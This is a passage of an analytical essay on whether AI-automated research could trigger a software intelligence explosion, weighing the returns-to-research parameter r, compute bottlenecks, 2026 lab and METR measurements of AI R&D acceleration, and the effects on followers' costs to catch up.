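In these models, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles. That input is researchers' work and, in some models, the compute for their experiments. If r is 1, doubling the input doubles efficiency. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it rises by 41%.

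Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research those chips can do in a month. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

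| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make training about 1,000 times more efficient. The acceleration in the last two rows could not continue forever in reality, because efficiency must eventually approach some limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allowed for such a limit and for uncertainty about the initial speed-up and r. They estimated a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one.

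Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho pointed out that several assume efficiency grows 3-fold a year, whereas he thinks 10-fold is more likely. That would make the exponential growth rate 2.1 times as high, so an estimate of 0.8 would become 1.7 if research inputs grew at the same rate as before.

The simple model also equates cheaper training with more research. But the number of copies of a model a developer can run depends on the cost of running it, which can change independently of the training cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled two kinds of progress. More capable AIs can take over more research tasks, and more efficient ones do more work per unit of compute on tasks they already perform. An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli found that capability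 probably does, while efficiency is borderline. In the simulations, 49% ended in an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined.

### Experiments use compute

A researcher with a new idea has to test it, and a million researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would have to wait their turn. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if experiment compute is the only thing that limits research. Their equation for algorithmic efficiency A is

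dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is experiment compute, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so λ/β plays the part of r. If E stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero, however many AI researchers the developer runs.

They applied this to METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the doubling time would become about 14 months.

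OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. On that path, AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

To check part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The result supports the link between compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that only experiments limit research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software explosion from the start.

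An appendix to the paper adds research labour, L, to the equation by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is labour's share of the work. With fixed chips and AI labour that grows in proportion to A, the feedback accelerates only if α × r is greater than 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. An estimate of 1.5 for r would imply an explosion in the simple model but slowing progress in this one.

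Adding researchers also helps less than making each one faster. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. Some members will duplicate work or wait for each other's results. Copies of the same model may be especially likely to try the same ideas. But a large group can divide a problem into specialised parts, and AI copies could take on narrow specialities that no laboratory would hire a person for.

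Buying more chips would speed up research in any of these models. But *More compute -> people run more experiments*, a LessWrong post, explains why steady growth in chips doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen. If software and hardware each grow exponentially, so does their product, and its growth rate rises only if the growth rate of software or hardware rises.

### Did past gains depend on larger runs?

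Estimates of r may also be too high because they attribute gains from larger training runs to research. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress up to 2023 to two changes that save more compute at larger scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, training runs could not grow much, and the savings from such changes would stop growing. Ho concludes that existing models of the explosion overstate the returns to research for this reason, and that an explosion is less likely than he used to think.

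He doesn't rule out large gains without more chips. AI systems that do research might find methods that help a great deal without a larger training run, or they might produce better data and practice environments. But he suspects such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Some ideas also only work on larger models. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

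Davidson replied in November 2026 that the correction to r is probably small. He accepts that if a method saves 10% in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger, counting the 75% would make r look too high. But he says companies probably compare each new model with methods that are only months old, and training runs grow much less in that time. In his invented example, a company finds a 3.3-fold yearly efficiency gain with its normal measurement and a 2.5-fold gain when it tests the new methods at the old scale.

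That correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by 24%. When estimates are this close to 1, even a small correction could change the answer. An r of 1.5 would become 1.14, still above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would become 0.91, below it.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

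In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

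Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the rate could rise because the agents improved or because people learned what to ask for. The rate could also understate the improvement if people now give the agents harder tasks. It doesn't measure how much the completed tasks improved OpenAI's models.

Anthropic tried to measure how much of all its research and development work AI did. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. By August, AI led 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

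A model may overestimate its own family's contribution, though Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators check such figures. More fundamentally, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can take over every well-specified task and still leave people with the essential but hard-to-specify work in between. He points to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

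### Did Anthropic's progress speed up?

METR made the most thorough attempt to measure progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

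The main evidence is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's ability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated 1.9-fold increase in its growth rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without the unreleased models, someone could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

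METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Training compute grew no faster than before, so Cotra reasons that better methods had to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The speed-up must keep growing to offset diminishing returns, so she guesses it is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 times, though people tend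 to be poor judges of their own productivity.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic assumed a much stronger bottleneck. Its staff reported being four times as productive with Claude Mythos, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and offers a guess that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. In a model like Cotra's, with methods improving 2.5 times as fast, the 40-times requirement implies that labour has a weight of only about a quarter in research, while the five-times requirement implies more than half.

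Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He still finds it plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The result doesn't quite refute Whitfill and colleagues, because their model depends on experiment compute, which may have grown faster even if training compute did not.

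None of these measurements tests the original claim directly, because no developer's chips were fixed. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, and progress could double in speed even if r were well below 1. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its analysis of several specific bottlenecks is redacted. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "it could still go either way". A better test would give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they find.

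### What faster research would mean for entry

Suppose AI research doubles the exponential growth rate of training efficiency, so that efficiency rises 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. A follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both start with the same methods, and chip prices don't change. The table shows the results after two years, starting from a model that costs $100 million to train today.

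| Case | Follower's cost to match today's model | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | $11 million | 10 times |
| Faster gains that reach everyone | $1.2 million | 10 times |
| Faster gains that stay with the leader | $11 million | 90 times |

If the gains spread, matching an old model becomes much cheaper and followers are fewer months behind. In the earlier calculation, a follower with a tenth of the compute was 12 months behind the leader. With methods improving 9-fold a year, the gap shrinks to about 8 months, although the leader makes more progress each month. Dangerous abilities would also spread sooner. For example, Ho suggests that novices might soon be able to train their own models that can help them make biological weapons.

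If the gains stay with the leader, the follower can still match today's model for $11 million, but it can no longer match the best models. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently thinks its rivals don't yet know some of what makes its research faster, and could use that knowledge if they had it.

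Even without secrecy, automation makes chips more important to research. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, a follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of its compute can do about 32% as much research. Once AI does the labour, the amount of labour also depends on the follower's chips, and the figure falls to 10%. Chinese developers' large supply of talent would then make up for less of their shortage of chips.

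A follower could instead pay to use a leader's AI systems for research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a team of 100 researchers would spend about $60 million over 250 working days, more than ten times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run. The team would also be limited to the models on sale, while the leaders' own researchers use stronger, unreleased ones.
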